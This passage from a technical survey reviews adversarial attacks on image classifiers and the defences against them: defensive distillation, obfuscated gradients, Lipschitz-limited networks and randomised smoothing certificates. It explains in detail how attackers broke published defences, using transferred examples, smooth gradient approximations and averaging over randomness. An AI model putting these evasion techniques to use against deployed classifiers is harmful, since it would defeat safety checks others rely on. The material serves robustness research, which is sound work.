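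The substitute does not have to be very accurate. To attack a traffic sign classifier, the researchers trained two substitutes with 71% accuracy and one with 60%. Examples made on these substitutes using the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.3 fooled the target 64% to 69% of the time, and the least accurate substitute did about as well as the others or better. The attack also worked on digit classifiers that the researchers trained through commercial services. After 800 queries, it fooled Amazon's model on 96.19% of the altered digits and Google's on 88.94%.

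One test of distillation used MNIST networks distilled at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. The fast gradient sign method did poorly when it used the distilled networks' gradients, but at every temperature the networks misclassified adversarial examples made on an undistilled substitute network. The distilled networks therefore still mislabelled inputs near ordinary digits, but the direct attack had not found those inputs.

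The same comparison exposed a weakness in one-step adversarial training. When the researchers trained a network on changes of ε = 0.15 and attacked it with ε = 0.3, the direct attack succeeded 10.12% of the time and the transferred attack 38.54%. Training with ε = 0.3 reduced these rates to 0.91% and 1.31%. They concluded that making a model insensitive to tiny changes around its training data can be a form of gradient masking. Gradient penalties, which act at or very near the training examples, carry the same risk.

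*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016), a survey by Papernot and several colleagues, states this as a general rule. If a defence disrupts the method of finding adversarial examples but doesn't correct the model's wrong predictions, attackers can still use examples transferred from another model.

Carlini and Wagner made adversarial examples transfer more reliably by seeking confident mistakes. They changed their attack so that the target class's logit had to exceed every other logit by a chosen margin, κ. Between two ordinary MNIST networks, almost every example transferred once κ reached about 20. Transfer from an ordinary network to a distilled one reached 100% only at κ = 40, so distillation made transfer harder but did not prevent it. They recommended that anyone proposing a defence check whether high-confidence examples from an undefended model also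 fool the defended one.

### The extended version of distillation

In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) acknowledged both kinds of attack and redesigned the defence. The new version keeps the temperature at 1 throughout, which removes the cause of the inflated logits. It still trains two networks. The first now supplies a measure of uncertainty instead of soft labels, and the second has an extra "outlier" class for suspicious inputs.

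To measure uncertainty, the defender runs each training example through the first network several times with dropout, which switches off a random selection of units on each run. If the logits vary a lot between runs, the network is uncertain about the example. Let σ(x) be this variation and σₘₐₓ its largest value in the training set. The second network's label for x gives

- a probability of α · σ(x)/σₘₐₓ to the outlier class,
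- the remaining probability to the correct class, and
- nothing to the other classes.

Papernot and McDaniel used 20 runs and α = 0.9, so an example with half the maximum uncertainty has a label of 55% for its correct class and 45% for the outlier class. To deal with very small changes, they also added a term to the training loss based on the gap between the correct class's logit and the others.

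They tested the method on MNIST. The defended network classified 97.28% of unaltered digits correctly, compared with 98.41% for the same network without the defence, and wrongly rejected fewer than 1% as outliers. Three attacks caused errors in the undefended network 90.8%, 92.2% and 96.0% of the time. The defended network recovered the correct label or detected the attack for a large share of fast-gradient and saliency-map examples, provided the change to the image had a straight-line length below 4. An optimisation attack based on Carlini and Wagner's could still evade the defence with some settings.

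The argument that this version does not rely on gradient masking is based on transferred attacks. Papernot and McDaniel made adversarial examples on substitute models with the same architecture and training data as the target, some trained with the defence and some without. These examples caused error rates similar to those of direct attacks. This is better evidence than the original defence had, because if the defended network had merely hidden its gradients, examples from an undefended substitute would probably have fooled it much more often than direct attacks did.

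But similar error rates could also mean that the direct and transferred attacks failed to find the same mistakes. None of the three attacks was new or designed around the uncertainty labels, and Papernot and McDaniel call the evaluation preliminary. The extended version also does little to support the original, since it drops the high temperature that produced the impressive results.

### Does distillation still stop untargeted attacks?

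Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, argued that critics had misunderstood how distillation failed. They claimed to prove that it gives complete protection against untargeted attacks but cannot stop even simple targeted ones. An untargeted attack tries to cause any wrong label, usually by increasing the loss on the correct class, while a targeted attack tries to cause a particular wrong label by reducing the loss on that class.

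The proof uses the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit. As the training temperature rises, the probability of the correct class at temperature 1 approaches 1. In an untargeted attack, the derivative for the correct class is this probability minus 1, which approaches zero. A targeted attack treats a wrong class as the correct label. The derivative for that class is its tiny probability minus 1, which approaches −1, so the attack has a strong gradient to follow.

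This explains why some attacks succeed and others fail, but it does not show that the network is secure against untargeted attacks. The proof concerns the gradient of one loss function and does not measure how far an input is from the decision boundary. A successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted attack, because it causes a wrong label. An untargeted attacker can therefore try every wrong class and keep the smallest change that works. When Carlini and Wagner did this with their straight-line-distance attack, the average change needed on distilled networks was 1.7 for MNIST and 0.36 for CIFAR-10, and the attack again succeeded every time.

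Katzir and Elovici trained networks to distinguish two MNIST digits and distilled them at T = 30. The untargeted fast gradient sign method usually failed against these networks, but the targeted version worked. This surprised them because, with only two classes, any misclassification means that the network chose the other digit.

The two attacks should in fact take exactly the same step. Let class 1 be correct, with logits z₁ and z₂ and probabilities P₁ and P₂. The input gradients of the two losses are

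- untargeted: P₂ · (∇z₂ − ∇z₁)
- targeted: −P₁ · (∇z₂ − ∇z₁).

The untargeted method moves each feature in the direction of the first gradient's sign, and the targeted method moves it against the sign of the second. Both therefore shift the input by ε · sign(∇z₂ − ∇z₁). The size of the gradient does not matter unless the computer rounds it to zero. This is likely only for the untargeted attack, because P₂ is tiny and P₁ is close to 1. In a two-class network, the apparent protection therefore comes from limited numerical precision, and an attacker could get around it by using higher precision or dividing the logits by T.

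Katzir and Elovici also accept that a distilled network mislabels most of the adversarial examples crafted against an undistilled network with the fast gradient sign method, an untargeted attack. They explain that distillation makes a network more certain of its label, whether that label is right or wrong. This explanation is reasonable, but if it is correct, distillation cannot protect a network completely.

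The most direct test is in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), which attacked distilled networks without a target class or gradients. Its boundary attack uses only the network's final label. It starts from an image the network already mislabels, such as random noise, and moves gradually towards the original. At each step, it tries a random sideways move that keeps its distance from the original, then a small move closer. It keeps the new image only if the label is still wrong. The attack adjusts the size of the sideways moves so that about half of them still give a wrong label, which helps it follow the decision boundary.

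The attack never computes a gradient, so rounding cannot stop it, but it requires a lot of computation. On a large ImageNet network, it used about 1.2 million predictions per image, while Carlini and Wagner's attack used 16,000 predictions and 16,000 gradient calculations.

The boundary attack broke distilled networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, while the fast gradient sign method failed on both. Based on the square roots of the median squared distances that Brendel and colleagues report, the typical change to an image was about 8% larger with distillation on MNIST and 52% larger on CIFAR-10. Like Carlini and Wagner's results, these suggest a modest benefit on CIFAR-10. But Brendel and colleagues used Carlini and Wagner's training code, so the agreement does not show that a different distilled network would benefit in the same way.

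Another of Katzir and Elovici's results is more reliable. They trained a single network at a high temperature on ordinary labels, then set the temperature to 1, and found that it matched a distilled network in accuracy and resistance to attack. The soft labels and the second round of training therefore seem to have added little. This fits Papernot and colleagues' finding that distillation at a temperature of 1 gave no protection on CIFAR-10.

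Katzir and Elovici conclude more broadly that blocking targeted attacks would make a network unable to learn, because such attacks use the same gradients as training. But a defence can keep those gradients as long as following them leads to no mislabelled input within the attacker's budget. Adversarial training makes some progress towards this without stopping the network from learning.

### Obfuscated gradients in later defences

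Other researchers soon repeated the mistake with different techniques. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, whose designers had argued without proof that they resisted white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking that follows from the design of the defence. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially, within the attack budgets set in the original papers.

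"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" describes three reasons a defence's gradients can be useless to an attacker, and a way around each. One is shattered gradients, which occur when part of the defence has no useful derivative or is numerically unstable. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Distillation was not among the nine defences the paper examined, but its rounding errors are closest to this type.

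To attack such a defence, Athalye and colleagues run the network normally to get its output, then compute the gradient with a smooth approximation in place of the step that obstructs it. If that step cleans an image while changing it very little, the approximation can simply return its input unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but following it over many iterations still leads to an adversarial example.

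Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomly change the network or the input each time they classify. A gradient from one random draw may be useless for the next, so the attacker can average the gradient over many draws to look for a perturbation of the input that works for most of them.

Exploding or vanishing gradients often come from defences that run a long chain of calculations before classifying. PixelDefend, for instance, uses a generative model to replace an image with a nearby, more probable one. Athalye and colleagues attacked it with the same kind of smooth approximation. For other defences of this type, they suggest searching over different variables, chosen so that the attacker needn't differentiate through the long calculation.

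| Defence | Data | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy against the adapted attack |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Cropping, compressing or rebuilding images | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Gradient masking can also weaken an otherwise effective defence. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80% on attacked CIFAR-10 images. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, which was worse than the 47% they measured for adversarial training alone under the same perturbation limit. The combined network had been trained on adversarial examples from an attack that the encoding weakened, so the training did not prepare it for a stronger one.

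The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce accuracy below the level claimed for either one, although one claim was only about 16% at a budget of 0.015.

### Tests for false robustness

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masked gradients:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
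- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change does not always succeed.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks do not.
- Allowing larger changes does not increase the success rate.

Each of these would be impossible, or at least very unlikely, if the attacks worked properly. For example, a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. For random sampling, Athalye and colleagues suggest trying at least 100,000 points within the budget.

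Distillation showed at least two of the signs. Transferred examples were more effective than direct attacks, and the earlier attacks failed in Carlini and Wagner's tests even with no limit on the change to the input. Thermometer encoding had also shown a warning sign in its designers' own results, where black-box attacks reduced accuracy to 67% and white-box attacks only to 80%. Fu and colleagues' network with heavy label smoothing showed the first sign, since a one-step attack fooled it more often than a 20-step one.

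These checks can reveal a faulty test, but Athalye and colleagues caution that they may not catch every case. They therefore also call for an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker must be allowed to adapt again. They compare this final attack to evaluating a model on test data that was not used in training.

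The attacker's assumed limits also need to be realistic. Athalye and colleagues argue that an attacker should at least know the network's architecture and training method and be able to submit inputs. They reject artificial limits on computation, such as allowing only a few thousand steps. A classifier is no more robust if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one.

When a test uses several attacks, they recommend counting an image as safe only if it withstands all of them. Suppose one attack fools the network on half of the images and another fools it on the other half. Reporting the result of only one attack would give an accuracy of 50%, although an attacker who tried both would fool the network on every image. Finlay and Oberman avoided this error in their tests of gradient penalties.

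Even a careful adaptive evaluation gives only an upper limit on robustness, because a later attack may succeed where the others failed. A single successful attack breaks a defence, so a defender has to show that no attack within the budget can work. Two other defences accepted at the same conference claimed to prove this, and Athalye and colleagues left them out of their study.

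## Smoothing that proves a safe distance

To prove that no attack within a given budget can succeed, a defender has to limit how fast the scores can change at every point the attacker can reach. A gradient penalty controls the slope only at or near the training examples. Two later forms of smoothing limit it throughout the input space. One restricts every layer of the network, and the other, randomised smoothing, takes a vote over noisy copies of the input. Both give a certified radius, which is a distance around an input within which the label provably cannot change.

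Researchers usually report certified accuracy at a chosen radius, which is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and whose certified radius is at least that large. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with limited slopes, that a wrong label can also have a certified radius, so the measure counts only correct labels.

An ordinary network may also be robust without anyone being able to prove it. For networks with ReLU units, deciding whether a misclassified input lies within a set distance of a given input is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Both forms of smoothing avoid this problem by giving the classifier a slope limit that the defender knows in advance.

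### Multiplying the layers' limits

A network applies its layers one after another, so its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, the constant under straight-line distance is the matrix's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU units never increase the distance between two inputs, so their constant is 1.

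Let L be the resulting limit for the whole vector of class scores. An input change δ moves this vector by at most L · ‖δ‖. The top class loses its lead fastest if its score falls while the runner-up's rises by the same amount. If each score moves by t, the vector moves by √2 · t and the lead shrinks by 2t, which is √2 times as much. With a margin of m, the certified radius is therefore

R = m / (√2 · L).

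This is the margin-over-slope bound, where the slope of the lead is at most √2 · L. A network with L = 1 and a margin of 0.5 has a certified radius of about 0.35. Computing this radius takes no longer than an ordinary prediction.

The product of the layers' constants can be far larger than the true constant, because one layer may shrink the direction that the previous layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two features by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100. Together they return the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1 and the computed radius is 100 times too small.

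ReLU units cause a similar loss. A network can compute the absolute value |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), which is √2 times as long, so its constant is √2. The last layer adds the two ReLU outputs and also has a constant of √2. The product is 2, although the slope of |x| never exceeds 1. Ten such steps in a row still compute |x|, but the product of their constants is 1,024.

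### Layers that preserve length

Both problems become smaller if no layer stretches or shrinks its input. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length, so all of the matrix's singular values are 1. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, which makes the product of the layer limits exact for the linear part of the network.

Moustapha Cissé and colleagues used this idea in Parseval networks in 2017. For each weight matrix W, they added a penalty to the training loss:

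(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where I is the identity matrix, the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and β sets the penalty's strength. The penalty is zero only when W is orthogonal. But driving it to zero after every training update takes too much computation, so in practice the matrices end up only close to orthogonal. Small errors then multiply. If each of 30 layers has a constant of 1.05 instead of 1, the product is about 4.3, and a radius computed with L = 1 would be more than four times too large.

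Spectral normalisation, which Takeru Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018 for image-generating networks, enforces the limit by dividing each matrix by its largest singular value. But the division shrinks every other direction too. The two layers in the earlier example would each leave one feature unchanged and multiply the other by 0.01, so together they would shrink both features to a hundredth. The limit of 1 would be valid but 100 times too large, and margins would be tiny.

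Later networks make each matrix orthogonal by construction. Training adjusts a set of unrestricted numbers, and a formula converts them into an orthogonal matrix. One such formula is the Cayley transform, (I − A)⁻¹(I + A), where A is a matrix whose transpose is −A. In two dimensions, A contains a single free number a, and the result is a rotation by 2 · arctan(a), which is orthogonal for every value of a. Asher Trockman and Zico Kolter extended this to convolutional layers in 2021 by applying the transform to the layer's Fourier representation.

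The units between the layers also have to preserve length. In 2019, Cem Anil and colleagues replaced ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts small groups of values. Sorting only rearranges the numbers, so it keeps the vector's length. To compute |x|, the first layer can produce (x/√2, −x/√2), which has the same length as x. Sorting gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and a last layer with constant 1 combines these into |x|. The product of the limits is now 1, the true constant.

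Anil and colleagues proved that sorting networks with limited weights can approximate any single-output function that obeys the same Lipschitz limit. Brau and colleagues caution that the proof uses max-norm geometry and does not immediately extend to the straight-line distances used in most certificates. They also cite a 2025 proof that ReLU networks can do the same if each layer adds its result to its input.

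### Training for a large margin

A network with a known Lipschitz constant can still have useless certificates if its margins are close to zero. Yusuke Tsuzuku, Issei Sato and Masashi Sugiyama addressed this in 2018 with Lipschitz-margin training. To aim for a certified radius of ε, their method adds √2 · L · ε to the score of every class except the correct one before computing the loss. The loss is then low only if the correct class's score originally exceeded the others by clearly more than that amount. With L = 1 and ε = 0.25, the amount is about 0.35.

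Shrinking all the scores gets around a plain slope penalty, but neither shrinking nor enlarging them can lift a margin above the handicap, because the margin and the handicap change by the same factor. Enlarging the scores lowers the loss on inputs whose margin already exceeds the handicap, but it doesn't change their certified radius, which depends only on the ratio of the margin to L.

GloRo, a method from 2021, achieves a similar effect by adding an "uncertain" class, which scores √2 · L · ε higher than the best rival class. The network certifies an input at radius ε only if its chosen class scores higher than this extra class. BRONet, from 2025, uses a loss that gives less weight to inputs whose margins are already well above the target.

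Brau and colleagues illustrate the result by following one CIFAR-10 image towards the decision boundary of two networks. An ordinary network's margin started at 10.2 but fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The scores of a network with L = 1 changed much more slowly, and its certified radius was about 0.24.

### What Lipschitz-limited networks can certify

The strongest recent results come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). Earlier networks recalculated their orthogonal matrices from unrestricted numbers at every training step. LipNeXt starts with orthogonal matrices and updates each one by multiplying it by a small rotation. The program approximates the rotation with only a few matrix multiplications and corrects the accumulated errors once per pass through the data.

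Hu and colleagues also avoid convolutions. They prove that a convolution on a single channel of an image, with wrap-around edges, preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image and perhaps reverses the sign of its pixel values. Their network therefore shifts some channels by one pixel and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. These changes let them train networks with up to two billion parameters, while most earlier networks of this type had at most 32 million.

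They compared LipNeXt with earlier designs on CIFAR-10. AOL, from 2022, uses almost orthogonal layers. The radii are straight-line distances with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, so a radius of 36/255 is about 0.14.

| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cayley layers (2021) | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
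| AOL (2022) | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet (2025) | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| Larger LipNeXt, extra generated images (2026) | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

AOL certified more images at the largest radius than any other network trained without extra data, but it was the least accurate on unaltered images. The best LipNeXt result depended on synthetic training images from a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. Without extra images, making LipNeXt larger eventually reduced its certified accuracy because it overfitted the small training set. More data helps other designs too, but Brau and colleagues cite a finding that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 grows by only about 5 percentage points each time the training set doubles.

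ImageNet remains much harder. At a radius of 36/255, LipNeXt's certified accuracy was 41.2%, compared with 40.7% for BRONet trained with extra generated images. Another LipNeXt network, trained for a radius of 1.0, reached 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for an earlier design. But it labelled only 41.0% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 57.0% for the LipNeXt network trained for the smaller radius.

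Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are even harder to certify this way. Their attention layers multiply quantities that each depend on the input, so the slope can grow without limit as the input grows. Researchers have designed replacement layers with limited slopes, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

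A mathematically correct certificate can also fail in software. The power method, the usual way to estimate a matrix's largest singular value, approaches the true value from below. If the program stops early, its estimate of L is too small and the certified radius is too large. James Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in GloRo's published code. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test digits at a radius of 1.58, but attacks found more adversarial examples within that distance than the certificates allowed. Some newer algorithms approach the largest singular value from above, so stopping early makes the certified radius smaller but still valid. Low-precision arithmetic, which LipNeXt uses to speed up training, is another possible source of error.

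### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing is the noise averaging that removed the pocket in the one-dimensional example. It needs no special layers and works with any base classifier f. The smoothed classifier g is

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + ν) = c).

Here ν is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every feature. Unlike a network trained on noisy inputs, which makes a single prediction from a single input, g decides by vote each time it is used.

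Xiaoyu Cao and Neil Gong proposed a similar vote, called region-based classification, in 2017. Their method labelled many points in a region around the input and returned the most common label, but they did not prove a guarantee. Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues then proved one for a method called PixelDP. They used inequalities from differential privacy, a theory that limits how much one person's data can affect a published result. In PixelDP, these inequalities limit how much a small change to the input can affect the average vote. Lecuyer and colleagues used the method to train the first certified classifier for ImageNet.

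Bai Li and colleagues proved a larger radius, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest one possible from the vote shares alone. Let pA be the share of noisy copies that f assigns to the most common class and pB the share for the runner-up. The label of g cannot change within a straight-line distance of

R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

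The function Φ(z) gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(pA) is about 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is about −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

### Why a small shift cannot reverse the vote

The theorem assumes nothing about f except its vote shares, so the proof must cover the worst f that could have produced them. Suppose f labels 99% of the noisy copies "cat" and the rest "dog". When an attacker moves the input by a distance d, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by the same amount. Some regions of the input space then contain more copies than before, and others contain fewer.

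The worst classifier would lose the most "cat" votes by putting its "dog" region in the part of the cloud farthest in the direction of the shift, where the number of copies grows by the largest factor. The boundary of that region is a flat surface at right angles to the shift. The region must contain 1% of the copies before the shift, so the boundary is 0.5 × 2.326 = 1.16 from the original input.

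Moving the input by d brings the centre of the cloud that much closer to the surface. The share of "cat" votes falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.99) − d/σ).

After a shift of 1.0, the "cat" share is still about 63%. It reaches 50% only when the centre of the cloud touches the surface, after a shift of 1.16. The share falls no faster for any other classifier with the same initial vote.

With more than two classes, the same argument gives a lower limit on the top class's vote share and an upper limit on the runner-up's. At radius R, the two limits are equal. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed without more information about f, because the classifier with the flat boundary fits the observed votes and changes its label just beyond R.

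The theorem can also be stated as a Lipschitz bound. If p(x) is the share of votes for one class, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a slope of at most 1/σ everywhere. Averaging over noise therefore limits the slope even if f itself changes abruptly, whereas orthogonal layers limit it through the network's design. Doubling σ halves the slope limit, but the radius doubles only if the vote shares stay the same, and they usually become less decisive with more noise.

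If f is linear, g has the same decision boundary as f, so the vote adds no robustness. The theorem then gives the true distance to the boundary. For any f, smoothing can certify a large region around a correctly labelled image only if f labels most noisy copies of that image correctly.

This is difficult for an ordinary network because the noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. A 224 by 224 ImageNet picture has 150,528 colour values. Noise with σ = 0.5 in each value has a total length of about 194, while the certified radius in the example is only 1.16. Cohen and colleagues therefore train f on images with the same level of noise. The theorem applies to any f, but *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows how sharply certified accuracy falls without this training.

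### Estimating the vote

Nobody can calculate the vote shares of a neural network exactly, so the defender has to estimate them by sampling. The procedure that Cohen and colleagues use to certify an input has four steps:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify another 100,000 noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Calculate a value that the candidate's true vote share exceeds with at least 99.9% confidence, and use it as pA.
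4. If pA is above one half, return the label and a radius of σ · Φ⁻¹(pA). Otherwise, abstain.

The second set of copies is necessary because using the same votes to choose the leading class and estimate its lead would bias the estimate. The last step assumes that all the other votes go to a single rival, so pB = 1 − pA. This is safe but can understate the radius. With σ = 0.5 and true shares of 60% for the leader and 20% for the runner-up, the full formula gives a radius of 0.27, while the simplified one gives 0.13.

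If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies vote for the candidate, pA is about 0.989, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 1.14 instead of 1.16. With 990 votes out of 1,000, pA is about 0.976 and the radius about 0.99. Even a unanimous vote leaves some doubt about pA, which limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ with 100,000 copies and about 3.2σ with 10,000.

### Certified accuracy from 2019 to 2026

Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. A change of that size could alter one colour value by 127 levels or 1,000 values by 4 levels each. At a radius of 3.0, their best certified accuracy was 12%. They chose the noise level separately for each radius, so no single classifier achieved all these results.

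Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues later improved the base classifier in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022). They removed the noise from each copy with a ready-made diffusion model, then labelled the result with an ordinary, highly accurate classifier. The theorem still applies because the two networks together act as f. Without any new training, this raised certified accuracy on ImageNet to 71% at a radius of 0.5, 14 percentage points above the previous best.

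However, the diffusion model sometimes misjudges the noise and produces an image that differs from the original. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) searched for noise that caused the most harmful of these errors and trained the classifier on the resulting images.

| Straight-line radius, ImageNet | Certified accuracy, Cohen and colleagues | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy, Hedayatnia and colleagues | Accuracy on unaltered images |
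|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 74% | 79% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 64% | 79% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 40% | 68% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 29% | 68% |

The improvement since 2019 is large at every radius, but the newer figures are imprecise. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet pictures, so their three-point lead over Carlini and colleagues at a radius of 0.5 is a difference of three pictures. The two teams also used different classifiers. When Hedayatnia and colleagues ran the earlier method with their own classifier, they obtained 62%, or 68% after fine-tuning the classifier on images from the diffusion model.

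The table also shows that more noise reduces ordinary accuracy. Cohen and colleagues' classifier labelled 67% of unaltered images correctly with σ = 0.25, 57% with σ = 0.5 and 44% with σ = 1.0. In Hedayatnia and colleagues' tests, accuracy fell from 79% to 68% when σ rose from 0.5 to 1.0. They needed the higher noise level to certify the larger radii, because at σ = 0.5 even a unanimous vote of their 10,000 copies could certify a radius of only about 1.6.

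On CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues' method had a certified accuracy of 43% at a radius of 0.5 and 22% at 1.0. Hedayatnia and colleagues reached 62.8% and 46.6% at the same radii on 500 test images. At a radius of 0.25, the best result in their comparison was 74.9%, from SmoothAdv, a 2019 method that trains the base classifier on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier.

Lipschitz-limited networks come close to this on CIFAR-10. The larger LipNeXt certified 68.6% of images at a radius of 72/255, or 0.28, and was far more accurate on unaltered images than the smoothed classifiers, although it had extra training data. On ImageNet, randomised smoothing does much better. It certified 64% of Hedayatnia and colleagues' small sample at a radius of 1.0, compared with 22.4% for LipNeXt. A smoothed classifier can use the best available image network, while a Lipschitz-limited network must leave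 out many of the components that make such networks accurate.

### The cost and the risk of a wrong certificate

Randomised smoothing needs far more computation than the single prediction that certifies a Lipschitz-limited network. In Cohen and colleagues' tests, certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Certifying ImageNet's 50,000 test images this way takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, according to *RRISE* (2026), a study of faster certification. Diffusion models can add much more computation. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) reports that one method, which removes the noise in several steps and repeats the process, took up to 52 minutes per image with 10,000 noisy copies.

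Lei and colleagues reduced this computation by training one network to ignore the noise and classify the image in a single pass. On ImageNet, their certified accuracy averaged 5.3 points higher than that of existing diffusion-based methods. Their method also cut total computation by a factor of 85 on average, because each noisy copy took far less work to classify, but the defender still has to classify thousands of copies.

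Lin and colleagues avoid most of these passes by treating the network as approximately linear around the input. They calculate how the noise would affect the class scores under this approximation and sample votes from the result. They report speed-ups of up to 494 times on small devices and higher certified accuracy than ordinary randomised smoothing. But because the votes come from the approximation, a certificate in Cohen and colleagues' sense would also require a bound on how far they can differ from the network's own votes. Such a bound is difficult to find when the noise is so much larger than the change it protects against.

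Making a prediction without certifying it takes less computation. With 100 noisy copies, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per image and was 65% accurate at σ = 0.25. The program abstains when the vote is too close, which happened for 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this by moving an image almost to the edge of its certified radius. The correct class may then lead by so little that the program abstains, even though the majority has not changed.

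Sampling also leaves a small chance that a certificate is wrong. Cohen and colleagues limit this chance to one in a thousand for each input, which would still allow about 50 wrong certificates on average among 50,000 images. Hu and colleagues consider this unacceptable where security is critical and argue that reducing the risk would take many more samples. But by the formula for a unanimous vote, with the number of copies kept at 100,000, lowering the permitted risk to one in a million reduces the largest certifiable radius only from about 3.8σ to 3.6σ. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that the permitted risk had little effect on certified accuracy.

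### Small changes to every pixel

Most of these certificates measure straight-line distance, so they guarantee little against an attacker who can change every feature slightly. If an image has n colour values and each changes by ε, the change has a straight-line length of ε√n. A certified radius of R therefore protects against every max-norm change only up to R/√n.

For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, √n is about 388. A radius of 1.0 protects against changes of up to 0.66 of a colour level per value, and even a radius of 3.0 covers only about two levels. Protection against the common test budget of 8/255 would need a radius of about 12. CIFAR-10 images are much smaller, so a radius of 1.74 would be enough, but that is still well above 1.0, the largest radius in Hedayatnia and colleagues' comparison.

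Gaussian smoothing cannot give a stronger guarantee from the vote shares alone. Cohen and colleagues proved that the changes it can certify form exactly a ball of radius R in straight-line distance, and the corners of the max-norm budget lie outside this ball once ε exceeds R/√n. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to certify other shapes with different noise, as well as a series of negative results for randomised smoothing. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) still states that converting from straight-line distance gives the best certified results for max-norm changes.

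The max-norm guarantee can stay the same at higher resolution because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, larger images remain recognisable under more noise. If each side of an image becomes four times as long, averaging blocks of 16 pixels reduces the noise by a factor of four, so σ and the certified radius can also be four times as large. The square root of the number of pixels grows by the same factor, which leaves the max-norm guarantee unchanged. However, present classifiers do not tolerate nearly enough noise to certify robustness to max-norm changes of up to 8/255 on ImageNet.

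Adversarial training does better against max-norm attacks, but it doesn't prove that a network is robust. Brau and colleagues report a best CIFAR-10 result of 74% accuracy under attack, from a network trained on 300 million generated images. That figure is an upper limit on the network's robustness, whereas certified accuracy is a lower limit.

### NIST's assessment

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists three mitigations for evasion attacks in its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning. It describes all three as having proved resilient, and adds reservations about each:

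- Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on ordinary data, and generating the examples makes training expensive.
- Randomised smoothing also reduces accuracy. It typically certifies only some of the test inputs, depending on the size of the change, the training data and the model.
- Formal verification, which uses mathematical solvers or similar tools to check a network's outputs, requires a lot of computation, does not scale well and supports only certain operations.

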